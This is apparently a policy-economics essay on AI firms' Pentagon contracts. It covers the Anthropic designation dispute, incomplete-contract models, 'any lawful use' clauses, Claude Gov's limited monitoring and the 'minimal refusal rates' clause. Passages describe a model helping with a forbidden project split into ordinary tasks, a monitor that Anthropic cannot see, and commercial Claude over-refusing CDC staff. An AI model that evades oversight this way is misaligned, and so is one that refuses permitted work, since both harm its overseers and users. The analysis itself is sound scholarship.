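Employees can raise c by protesting or leaving, as they did at Google over Project Maven in 2018. Thousands signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, and a few days later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

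Press accounts of internal emails put the contract at about $15 million at first, with hopes that it would grow to up to $250 million a year. Google's parent company already had annual revenue of more than $100 billion, and nobody was threatening to punish Google for leaving. With R so small and P at zero, a fairly modest c was enough to make Google leave. The employees won, but Google was under much weaker pressure to stay than Anthropic faced eight years later.

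Their victory did not last either. Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and then returned to Pentagon work. It apparently had less to lose by doing military work than before, or more to lose by staying out.

In March 2026, some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, in their personal capacities, according to the docket that Clearinghouse reproduces. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Siding publicly with a competitor against the government takes some courage. But the employees were objecting to the government's treatment of Anthropic, not to their own employers' contracts, and Google still made its new deal with the Pentagon that spring. They were also few compared with the thousands who signed the Maven letter,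 though signing a court brief is a bigger step than signing an internal letter.

Some investors also supported Anthropic. Clearinghouse's docket lists the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation among the organizations behind one brief. Both invest partly for social purposes, so their support is weak evidence of how ordinary shareholders would react.

The evidence on consumers is weaker still. On 28 February, the day after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, Claude passed ChatGPT to become the top free app in Apple's US ranking, according to Booth. Because the ranking is relative, Claude could rise without anyone deleting ChatGPT. The President had also just drawn attention to Claude by attacking its developer, and people who download a free app may never pay for it. The ranking suggests that some people approved of Anthropic's refusal, but estimating what the deal cost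 OpenAI would require knowing how many paying customers canceled in the following weeks, how many usually cancel, and how many came back.

### Small revenue and independence

A firm that earns 0.15 percent of its revenue from a customer should be able to refuse that customer's demands. Anthropic did refuse, and its revenue still rose by about 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the penalty, and by 47 percent in the third. Its valuation rose from about $380 billion early in the year to nearly $1 trillion by June.

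This is good evidence that Anthropic could survive the penalty it faced, but poor evidence about whether it could have survived the one Hegseth announced, because Lin suspended the broadest measures before the second quarter began. Demand for AI was also rising so fast that a company could lose a few billion dollars in sales and still report very rapid growth.

Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's products, which gave the company some protection that revenue shares do not measure and that a supplier with a weaker product might have lacked. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here." In April the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports that Lin cited.

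Yet Anthropic was making concessions before anyone threatened a penalty. Lin found no discussion of a supply-chain risk in the record until after the dispute became public in early 2026. By then, Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions, even though it could directly lose at most a contract worth less than 2 percent of its revenue. Either Anthropic lost little by dropping those restrictions, or it wanted something more than the profit from the contract.

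Executives may value future defense sales and political goodwill. If F is the expected value of these, the rule becomes that a firm drops a restriction if R + F + qP ≥ c. Future sales alone seem unlikely to matter much to a company as large as Anthropic is now. At its third-quarter rate, its revenue is about $68 billion a year, so the Pentagon would have to spend $6.8 billion a year on its products to supply a tenth of that. The 2025 agreement averaged at most $100 million a year. The sales argument was stronger when Anthropic was a twelfth of its present size, and is still stronger for smaller developers.

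Political goodwill is a better explanation, because the government's decisions as a regulator can affect all of a firm's sales. If good relations with the government kept Anthropic from losing even 1 percent of its annual revenue, they would protect $680 million, nearly seven times what the agreement could pay in a year. AI firms may have gained some of this goodwill by offering federal agencies nearly free products in 2025.

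The deals that OpenAI and Google made with the Pentagon in 2026 also fit this explanation, but their executives may have had a low c because they trusted the military to stay within the law or thought that supporting it was right. In that case, they needed neither a threat nor the hope of favors to make the deals. Their decisions alone don't show which motive they had.

I would put more weight on the government's reach than on either contract profits or future sales.

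As an AI firm's civilian business grows, any single Pentagon contract matters less to it, but it also has more sales that the government could threaten. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the Pentagon agreement's share of Anthropic's revenue fell by more than 90%, while the sales that a broad government restriction could interrupt grew twelvefold.

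## What procurement rules and contract terms reward

A contract for an AI model can set the price, the number of users and the hours the service must be available, because either side can check these and prove a breach in court. Safety is much harder to write into a contract. Suppose the Pentagon wants a model that summarizes intelligence reports without inventing facts. Requiring a minimum score on a set of sample reports would not ensure this, because the supplier can tune the model to the samples, and real reports will differ from them. A requirement to test carefully would be hard to enforce, because a judge would struggle to say how much care was enough. And no one can list in advance every situation in which the model might fail.

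Economists call a contract incomplete when it cannot specify or verify everything that matters and someone must decide the rest later. A supplier can save money on whatever the contract leaves out, and under a fixed price it keeps the saving.

### Cutting costs that nobody can check

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models when a government should hire a contractor instead of doing a job itself. In the model, a contractor can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e) without breaching the contract. Both sides can see the loss of quality, but neither can prove it to a court.

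If each unit of effort costs one dollar, the contractor gains c(e) − e. It therefore keeps cutting costs until one more unit of effort saves exactly one dollar:

c′(e) = 1

Society also bears the loss of quality, so it gains c(e) − b(e) − e and would like the contractor to stop when

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

The contractor cuts costs too far because each further cut lowers quality, and that loss doesn't reduce its profit. Suppose effort e produces a saving of c = 4√e and a loss of quality of b = 2√e, all in millions of dollars. The contractor maximizes c − e, so it sets 2/√e = 1 and chooses e = 4. Society's best choice maximizes c − b − e, so it solves 1/√e = 1, which gives e = 1. At e = 1, the saving is 4, the loss of quality 2 and the effort 1, so the net benefit is 1. At e = 4, the saving is 8, the loss 4 and the effort 4, so the net benefit is zero, but the contractor's own profit from the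 cuts is 4 instead of 3. The example simplifies the original model, in which the damage from each further cut never gets smaller, as it does here.

The contractor can also improve quality, but it gets paid for an improvement only if the government agrees to a new price. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. If preventing failures would cost the contractor $600,000 and be worth $1 million, the contractor would receive only $500,000 for doing it, so it would not prevent them.

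A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change, so does less of each. If that manager were irreplaceable, the example would give e = 0.25 and a net benefit of 0.75, which is better than the contractor's result. But the manager would have no more reason than the contractor to improve quality, and less if the government could easily find a replacement.

Hart and colleagues nevertheless favor private supply of weapons, because innovation matters greatly there and the government can limit the damage from cost-cutting by requiring a weapon to meet well-specified performance standards. They are more doubtful about private prisons, where the American Correctional Association's 463 standards mostly required a written procedure without specifying what it should contain. One company ran an immigration detention center in New Jersey under a contract that specified the types of workers it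 should hire. Without breaching the contract, it hired guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

Officials can specify an AI model's speed or its accuracy on a known task, much as they specify an aircraft's range. It is harder to specify how the model should behave in a situation nobody foresaw, just as it is hard to specify how a prison guard should behave in a riot. If a contract requires the supplier to have a safety policy, the supplier can comply by writing one.

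### Where the model fits AI firms badly

Hart and colleagues assume that the contractor has no other customer for the service, but a commercial AI firm has millions of others. If it skimps on safety in a model it also sells to banks and hospitals, it may lose their business. One can add this to the economic model by assuming that the firm bears a share k of the damage. The firm then stops cutting costs where c′(e) − kb′(e) = 1. With k = 0.5, the firm in the example chooses e = 2.25, and the net benefit rises from 0 to 0.75.

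However, reputation protects only the qualities that civilian customers can observe and care about. A bank will notice if a model invents figures in a loan report, but it will probably never hear about a failure on a classified network, and it doesn't need a model that can tell a military truck from a school bus. For purely military work, k may be close to zero.

A more serious problem is that the buyer may want fewer safeguards. In the basic model, the official wants what is best for society but cannot get a court to enforce all of it. If officials instead regard an AI model's refusals as a defect, the contractor can please them by removing safeguards, and better contract enforcement won't add safeguards they don't want. The Pentagon evidently wanted something like this. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that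 it proposed contract language asking OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", which the company says it rejected. Officials may sometimes be right, since a filter that blocks legitimate work makes the product worse.

The model also assumes that both sides know how good the product is, even if they cannot prove it, but with AI both may be wrong. In the litigation over Anthropic's designation, the government conceded that Claude posed no more risk to national security than any other "black box" model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. If neither side can see a weakness, the supplier may skimp on looking for it without either side knowing what was missed.

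### Paying for what gets measured

A buyer might respond by paying extra for the parts of performance it can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this can make matters worse. In their example, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may work harder, but they may also neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the test leaves out.

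Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same attention. For example, suppose a worker has two tasks and finds an hour of either equally tiring. The worker will divide the day between them only if another hour pays the same in both. If nobody can measure the second task, it earns no bonus, and any bonus for the first draws time away from it. The buyer may then do better to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, provided that the worker will do a reasonable job without one.

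An AI supplier faces the same choice when it assigns engineers to a military product. If the Pentagon bases renewals on the number of active users, an engineer who adds a popular feature brings in money, while one who finds a rare but dangerous failure brings in none, at least until the failure happens. Unless the firm's managers care about safety for other reasons, they will assign most of the engineers to features.

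In a memorandum dated 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to measure the use of AI systems and their effect on military missions, and to base future funding mainly on the results. He also made speed of deployment a measure of success and called for "model objectivity" benchmarks to be a main purchasing criterion. He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend.

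Usage is a reasonable measure of some kinds of quality, because soldiers will stop using a tool that keeps making obvious mistakes. But it often misses mistakes that users don't notice, such as a fluent summary that omits an important report. "Mission impact" could include the harm such mistakes cause, depending on how officials define it, but harm is usually harder to count than usage.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. A buyer can restrict what the agent does instead of rewarding results, for example by forbidding a supplier to release a new version without a particular check. It can also give the easily measured task to one agent and the rest to another. The Pentagon could pay a developer for speed and pay a different organization a fixed fee to look for failures.

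Reimbursing the supplier's costs would also remove the reward for skimping on safety, and Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work suggesting that concern for quality helps explain why governments use such contracts. But the supplier would have no reason to avoid waste. Hart and colleagues note that paying American hospitals this way proved extremely expensive. President Trump's order of April 2026 instead makes fixed prices the default, which gives suppliers the strongest reason to cut costs, including spending that protects quality.

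### What commercial purchases and prototype agreements waive

Ordinary procurement rules give officials some ways to examine a supplier's business. The government usually gives up many of these when it uses other transaction agreements or commercial-item rules, which cover products that the public already buys, though there are many exceptions.

| | Ordinary negotiated contract | Commercial-item purchase | Other transaction agreement for a prototype |
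|---|---|---|---|
| Cost data | Seller certifies its cost figures on large contracts awarded without competition | No certified figures | Whatever the parties negotiate |
| Audits | Government auditors can examine costs and prices | Few cost audits | Negotiable, though Congress's auditors generally keep access above $5 million |
| Intellectual property | Government's rights depend largely on who paid for development | Seller's usual license | Negotiable |

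Without certified cost data, officials cannot tell whether a low price reflects efficiency or thin testing, but the loss to safety is probably modest. The data show what a firm expected to spend when it agreed on a price, and under a fixed-price contract it does not have to spend that amount. An AI developer also spreads the cost of training and safety work over all its customers, so any share it assigned to the Pentagon would be largely arbitrary. Waiving the requirement for cost data mainly weakens the government's control over prices, and competition between several developers is a reasonable substitute for that control.

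With fewer audits, a commercial firm does not have to build a separate accounting system for one customer. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement as exempt from the federal cost accounting standards. Auditors might discover that a supplier had charged for tests it never ran, but under a fixed price there may be no such charge to examine. They also cannot judge whether a test was any good. For safety, the Pentagon needs access to test results and reports of failures, which ordinary cost audits do not provide. It can negotiate for that access in an other transaction agreement, but it has to think to ask because there is no standard clause.

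The intellectual property terms probably matter most. A developer that keeps the rights to its model can sell every improvement to other customers, so it has a strong reason to keep improving the model. The Pentagon then needs the developer's cooperation to inspect, alter or repair it. Hart and colleagues say the owner of an asset holds the "residual control rights", the power to decide whatever the contract leaves open. An AI firm that licenses its model keeps those rights over the model itself.

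Pentagon rules have traditionally required officials to buy commercial software under the license the seller offers the public, unless that license conflicts with federal procurement law or fails to meet users' needs. An AI firm's license normally includes its usage policy. A department that buys AI as a commercial product therefore accepts the supplier's restrictions on use unless it negotiates their removal.

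Hegseth's memorandum tries to reduce the dependence this creates. It requires program managers to insist on modular designs, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. If the Pentagon can swap one model for another in a few weeks, suppliers have to keep competing for its business long after the first sale. Hart and colleagues also expect competition to discourage harmful cost-cutting, but only where customers can judge quality, so they are more confident that it would work for schools than for hospitals. Easier switching will make AI firms compete on whatever the Pentagon notices and values, which may include fewer restrictions on how it uses their models.

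### What the July 2025 agreements contained

The agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI made with the Pentagon in 2025 were initially secret apart from brief announcements. The Intercept sued under freedom-of-information law and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, which it reports on in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to separate its interpretation from the contract language it quotes.

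The four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to what the documents call "warfighting". Besides software, the companies had to provide services such as briefings, training seminars and "tabletop exercises", in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI and brief officials on how adversaries were using the technology.

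The Pentagon could give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would report how well their models performed, describe what they expected future models to do, and give "feedback on DoD strategies for frontier AI adoption". The Pentagon hoped this exchange would help the companies refine their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

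Such an exchange can help the Pentagon and its suppliers learn what the other knows. A developer needs to know what the military work is to test a model properly for it. But the exchange also lets suppliers advise the Pentagon on how much of their own product to use. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told The Intercept that the documents seemed to be the first to detail how closely the developers and the Pentagon were collaborating.

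The companies were also to conduct "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", predicting dangers that their own future models might create. The reason given in the contracts is that AI developers have advanced forecasting methods and can see what is coming next. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this arrangement a conflict of interest. She said the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and tended to stress risks that suited them, such as an AI arms race. She would rather rely on independent assessors.

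Khlaaf's objection describes a multitask problem. A US government template for prototype agreements, *Agreement No. HR0011-XX-9-XXXX*, includes a task description, a schedule of milestones and payments, and reporting requirements. If the Pentagon pays for a risk forecast on such a schedule, an official can easily confirm that it arrived, but it is much harder to tell whether the company left out its most embarrassing worry. Still, the developer is the only party that knows much about an unreleased model, so an independent assessor would need its help too. The forecasts therefore seem useful, but unsafe to rely on alone.

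The money was also less certain than the $200 million ceilings suggested. According to HigherGov, the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the time of the award, about 1 percent of the ceiling, and the same initial amount to Anthropic. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI's record showed one dollar more and an end date a year later than originally planned. The records may leave out payments through other contracts, but they suggest that most of the money depended on later decisions. A supplier that hoped for the other $198 million had a reason to please officials on matters that the first agreement did not cover. Aircraft makers that sell in yearly batches have a similar reason.

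Later versions of the agreements required the companies to deliver more items. The government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also redacted an entire "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's February 2026 amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it had received for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks, so those agreements may include one.

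Some of this secrecy is surely necessary, but it also weakens one of the few forces that might restrain a supplier, since civilian customers cannot punish a firm for terms they never see. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms of the agreements for classified systems it announced with eight AI companies on 1 May.

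### The "any lawful use" clause

Hegseth's memorandum was one of three that he issued on 9 January. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes the three as an "AI-first" program to be carried out at wartime speed. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth's memorandum states that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any Pentagon contract for AI services.

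The same paragraph bans models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful. This demand is separate from the one about usage policies, since tuning is part of training and a usage policy is a contractual promise.

Nobody can list every military use of a general-purpose model in advance, so a contract for one will be incomplete. An "any lawful use" clause lets the Pentagon decide on uses the contract doesn't list, limited only by the law. With a usage policy, the supplier sets the limits beforehand, and the two sides may have to negotiate when a new use falls near one of them.

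Officials defended the clause mainly by arguing that a company should not decide how the country fights. At a meeting in February, Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Trump accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth also treated the matter as urgent, and called weapons buying "unacceptably slow", according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute critical of the Pentagon's rush to adopt AI.

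Hart and colleagues make an economic argument that partly supports this position, although they were writing about privatizing foreign policy and the armed forces. When a government must often change what it wants, a contractor with control rights can demand payment for every change. In an emergency, it could threaten to withhold something essential. A commander who has planned an operation around a model would not want to negotiate with its supplier the night before.

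Anthropic's behavior gave little sign of this danger. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had never objected to a specific military operation or tried to limit use case by case. The company also could not block a use by technical means, because its policy for the Pentagon was only a contractual promise and it could not directly see how the military used Claude. It was asking for two prohibitions fixed in advance. The Pentagon could still reasonably worry about disputes over their meaning, since people disagree about what counts as "mass" surveillance or autonomous warfare.

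Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and gave two reasons for keeping the prohibitions. He told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For instance, a buyer of personal data from brokers may once have needed hundreds of analysts to assemble it into profiles, but a model can do this in hours.

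The reliability argument is hard to answer by pointing to the law, because a lawful use can still exceed what a model can do safely. But the clause does not require the Pentagon to use a model for every lawful purpose. Officials could test Claude, agree that it was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and decide for themselves not to use it there. The disagreement is about who should decide when the supplier knows more about how the model fails and the military knows more about the mission. The surveillance argument concerns a gap in the law, which Congress could close for every supplier at once.

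Other critics object to settling these questions in contracts at all. Jessica Tillipman calls this "regulation by contract" and doubts that it suits subjects such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). Warren told Hegseth that the Pentagon has a duty to deploy AI with "meaningful constraints" that ensure compliance with American and international law. Khlaaf suspects that a model with minimal refusals would have few or no safeguards, but she shares the Pentagon's concern about corporate control, telling The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations".

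The memorandum does not define "lawful," so what the clause permits depends largely on who interprets it. The Pentagon's own lawyers will usually judge first, and a classified use may never come before a court. The clause permits more if "lawful" means only what statutes and treaties allow than if department policy counts too. Some existing limits on military AI are department policies, which the Pentagon can change itself. The memorandum also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute.

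A clause permitting every lawful use may also change how hard suppliers look for problems. A firm that can refuse a use has a reason to find out whether its model is fit for it. If the firm has already agreed to every lawful use, it can't refuse one because of an unfavorable result, and the written record may embarrass it if it surfaces after an accident. The firm's civilian reputation and its staff's professional pride are still reasons to look for problems. No study has measured which effect is stronger.

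Making the clause standard also removes some of the freedom to negotiate that drew Bowne's interviewees to other transaction agreements. Suppliers can still bargain under the order, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a limit on domestic surveillance that the company obtained in early 2026. But a supplier that wants a restriction now has to persuade officials to change or add to language that the secretary has told them to put in every AI contract.

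## How safety practices change for military customers

A firm's military contract and its model's safeguards can change separately, and neither has to match the firm's published usage policy.

Since June 2024, Anthropic's published policy has allowed the company to agree on different restrictions with governments. In January 2026, the published policy banned malicious hacking but gave no indication that the Pentagon's version permitted offensive cyber operations.

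### How the published policies changed

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. The rewritten policy dropped the ban on military use but kept "develop or use weapons" as an example of forbidden harm, The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). OpenAI said it wanted a clearer document. It was also working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software, and said in a statement quoted by Verdict that the old policy had left unclear whether such work was allowed.

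Defensive cybersecurity work explains why OpenAI changed its ban on military use, but not why it changed so much, since a one-sentence exception would have covered that work. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, said the new text put flexibility and compliance with the law ahead of safety. The old ban may also have had little effect. In 2023 OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban, and The Intercept found signs that military staff were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

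Anthropic made a narrower change in June 2024, when it allowed selected government agencies to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. It kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons, and limited the exception to models at the second level of its own AI risk scale. It said it was adapting its terms to governments' missions and legal powers, and that early warnings could give diplomats time to prevent a conflict.

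Meta prohibited the use of its Llama models, which are free to download and alter, for military, warfare, nuclear and espionage purposes, according to Mobile World Live. In November 2024 it made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave the company's reasons in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024). He argued that the world would settle on one open-source standard for AI and that America's security and economy would benefit if that standard were American rather than Chinese. Days before Meta made the exception, Reuters reported that researchers had used an older version of Llama to develop applications for China's military, evidently despite the ban.

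The written terms matter more for Meta than for OpenAI because a contractor with its own copy of Llama can retrain it without Meta's help. Scale AI was already retraining Llama for planning military operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses.

On 4 February 2025, Google deleted a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its AI principles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). The passage had ruled out technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) notes that the old principles had also ruled out AI intended mainly for surveillance. In *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, Google cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should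 lead. It added that AI had grown from a research topic into a technology used by billions.

Under the new principles, Google promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". Outsiders could have shown that Google broke the old rule by finding a weapons contract, but a breach of the new test is much harder to show because Google weighs the benefits and risks itself. Google still turns down some work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reports.

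Policies that sound alike can cover different things. OpenAI's policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may allow any monitoring the law authorizes. Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance had fewer exceptions, according to Gizmodo.

### Claude Gov and commercial Claude

Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic built for US national security agencies. The Pentagon began using it through partner companies in March 2025, and Anthropic announced it that June. Judge Lin's order of August 2026 and Anthropic's documents allow an unusually detailed comparison with the commercial product.

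| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Separate models that keep some of the same protections but refuse less in national security work |
| Monitoring | Software looks for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Software records a risk score for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
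| Usage policy, January 2026 | The public policy | Fewer restrictions; allows foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |
| Enforcement | Anthropic can warn, limit or cut off a user | By contract only; Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model |

The US District Court for the Northern District of California took most of these facts from Anthropic's filings, which the government did not rebut. Anthropic had a reason to emphasize how little it could do to a deployed model, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to sabotage one. But the same evidence meant that Anthropic would probably not know if the Pentagon broke Anthropic's rules, which was awkward for a company that markets itself on safety.

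The published evidence on training is vaguer. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) says the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and went through the same safety testing as other Claude models. Anthropic's legal complaint, quoted in Özden's *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (2026), says Claude Gov was less likely to refuse requests about military operations or threat analysis that would be prohibited in civilian use. Neither document gives a refusal rate. Claude Gov may also have scored differently from other Claude models on the same tests, because a test written for civilians might count help with a military operation as a failure.

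*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, applies to the company's general-access models. It says that some specialized models "don't fully fit this constitution" but does not name Claude Gov.

Özden, a law student, infers that Claude Gov could still refuse requests that directly contradicted its training, probably including requests for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On this view, the Pentagon was in effect asking Anthropic to build a different model. Lin treats the limits as purely contractual. Both could be right, because a model may refuse a blatant request and still help with a forbidden project split into ordinary tasks. A request to summarize one person's purchases looks much the same whether the analyst is investigating a single suspect or working through a million citizens. Software that compares requests could detect the pattern,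 but Claude Gov's monitor does not report to Anthropic.

### When a civilian safeguard blocks legitimate work

In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. The government later raised the episode repeatedly in court, but Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC was unhappy with the solution or thought Anthropic had limited the model maliciously or carelessly.

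The order does not describe the prompts, but it is easy to see how such refusals happen. A safeguard for the general public should block a type of request if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Suppose a harmful user could do $1 million of damage with the answer to a question about a dangerous virus, and a legitimate user would get $1,000 of benefit from it. If one in 500 members of the public who ask the question means harm, the expected damage from answering is $2,000 and the expected benefit is about $998, so the model should refuse. If only one in 100,000 CDC scientists who ask it means harm, the expected damage falls to $10 and the expected benefit is about $1,000, so the model should answer.

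A firm can relax a safeguard for a vetted customer, military or civilian, without caring less about safety. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes programs that let cybersecurity and life sciences users apply for adjusted safeguards.

The argument covers only the risk of a malicious user. A security clearance reduces that risk, but it does not make the model more reliable at military tasks or resolve a supplier's objections to officially authorized uses. Anthropic objected to dropping its last restrictions on both of those grounds, so the CDC's experience is a good argument for a government version of Claude but a poor one for removing those restrictions.

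### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The clause that OpenAI says it rejected appears in amendment P00003 to its 2025 prototype agreement. The amendment lists work that OpenAI would deliver, including testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". It defines these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It does not describe the military tasks involved.

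The Intercept had asked the Pentagon only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate page, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. When The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, without giving a date.

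OpenAI's denial is broader than the Pentagon's. OpenAI said it had "never agreed" to such language and that the Pentagon had removed the language from the draft at OpenAI's request. The Pentagon said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if a later amendment had replaced an earlier one that contained it. OpenAI signed another amendment on 27 February with the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all the text under that heading.

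An office processing hundreds of pages could plausibly release a draft by mistake, and OpenAI's statement is specific enough to be embarrassing if false. However, a signed page and a lawyer's first answer count against OpenAI's account, and nobody outside has seen the final text. It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed to the clause, but both its account and the document indicate that the Pentagon wanted it.

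Rewarding suppliers for the lowest refusal rate is a poor way to specify a product because it treats mistaken and justified refusals alike. Suppose a model refuses 30 of every 1,000 requests from military users, 25 by mistake and five for good reason. A careful supplier would spend months training the model to tell the difference, reducing refusals to five per 1,000. A supplier rewarded only for the lowest rate could reach zero in an afternoon by switching the safeguards off.

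Google appears to have given the Pentagon more influence over its safeguards than OpenAI has. Google's April 2026 agreement for classified networks requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to a report by The Information that CGTN (2026) summarizes. This could mean fixing refusals like the CDC's or removing protections, and the reported wording does not rule out the second. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal, called its terms "shameful" (Fortune, 2026).

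### Why the firms changed their policies

Firms may have loosened their rules because the Pentagon asked them to, because their rivals had done so, or because their leaders came to believe that democracies needed military AI.

The Pentagon's demands best explain the changes to contracts and models. Anthropic built Claude Gov based on what it called direct feedback from government customers, and later dropped most of its contractual limits when the Pentagon demanded it. Reuters reported that officials were pushing OpenAI and other companies to put their tools on classified networks without the usual limits.

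Demand is a weaker explanation of the published policies. OpenAI dropped its military ban 18 months before signing its $200 million agreement, and Google dropped its pledge five months before signing its own. The Pentagon was still cautious when OpenAI acted. Two months earlier, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks had said that most commercial AI was not "technically mature enough" to comply with the department's ethical principles. The firms may have been preparing for expected contracts, and OpenAI's reference to DARPA suggests that it was. But Llama was free, so Meta had less to gain from direct sales than from making its model the standard.

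Competition could have weakened the policies even if no executive's opinions changed. In the rule for when a firm gives way, c is the cost of dropping a restriction. Part of that cost is the value the firm's leaders place on preventing a use, but refusing prevents the use only if no rival will supply it. So

c = m + d × v

where v is the value of preventing the use, d is the chance that refusing would really prevent it, and m covers everything else, such as staff resignations and the leaders' wish to have no part in it. With n equally capable rivals that each refuse with probability r, independently of one another, d = rⁿ.

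For example, a firm with m = $50 million and v = $200 million might be offered a contract that would earn it $100 million in profit, with no penalty for refusing. If it has three rivals that are each 90 percent likely to refuse, d is about 0.73 and c is about $196 million, so the firm refuses. If each rival is only 50 percent likely to refuse, d falls to 0.125 and c to $75 million, so the firm takes the contract even though its leaders dislike the use as much as before. In practice, the rivals' decisions are not independent, because each firm that accepts makes refusal seem more pointless to the rest.

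Hegseth used much the same argument when he told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised its concerns. Anthropic still refused, and was the only leading developer to do so. It told the court that dropping its last limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". In the formula, this corresponds to a large m. Competition had more effect on Anthropic's general safety rules. In early 2026 it loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more powerful. Briefly's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes its explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

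The evidence that AI companies copied each other's military policies is mostly circumstantial. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all changed their policies within 13 months, but none cited a rival's policy as its reason. Companies seldom admit to following competitors, so the lack of such statements is only weak evidence against imitation.

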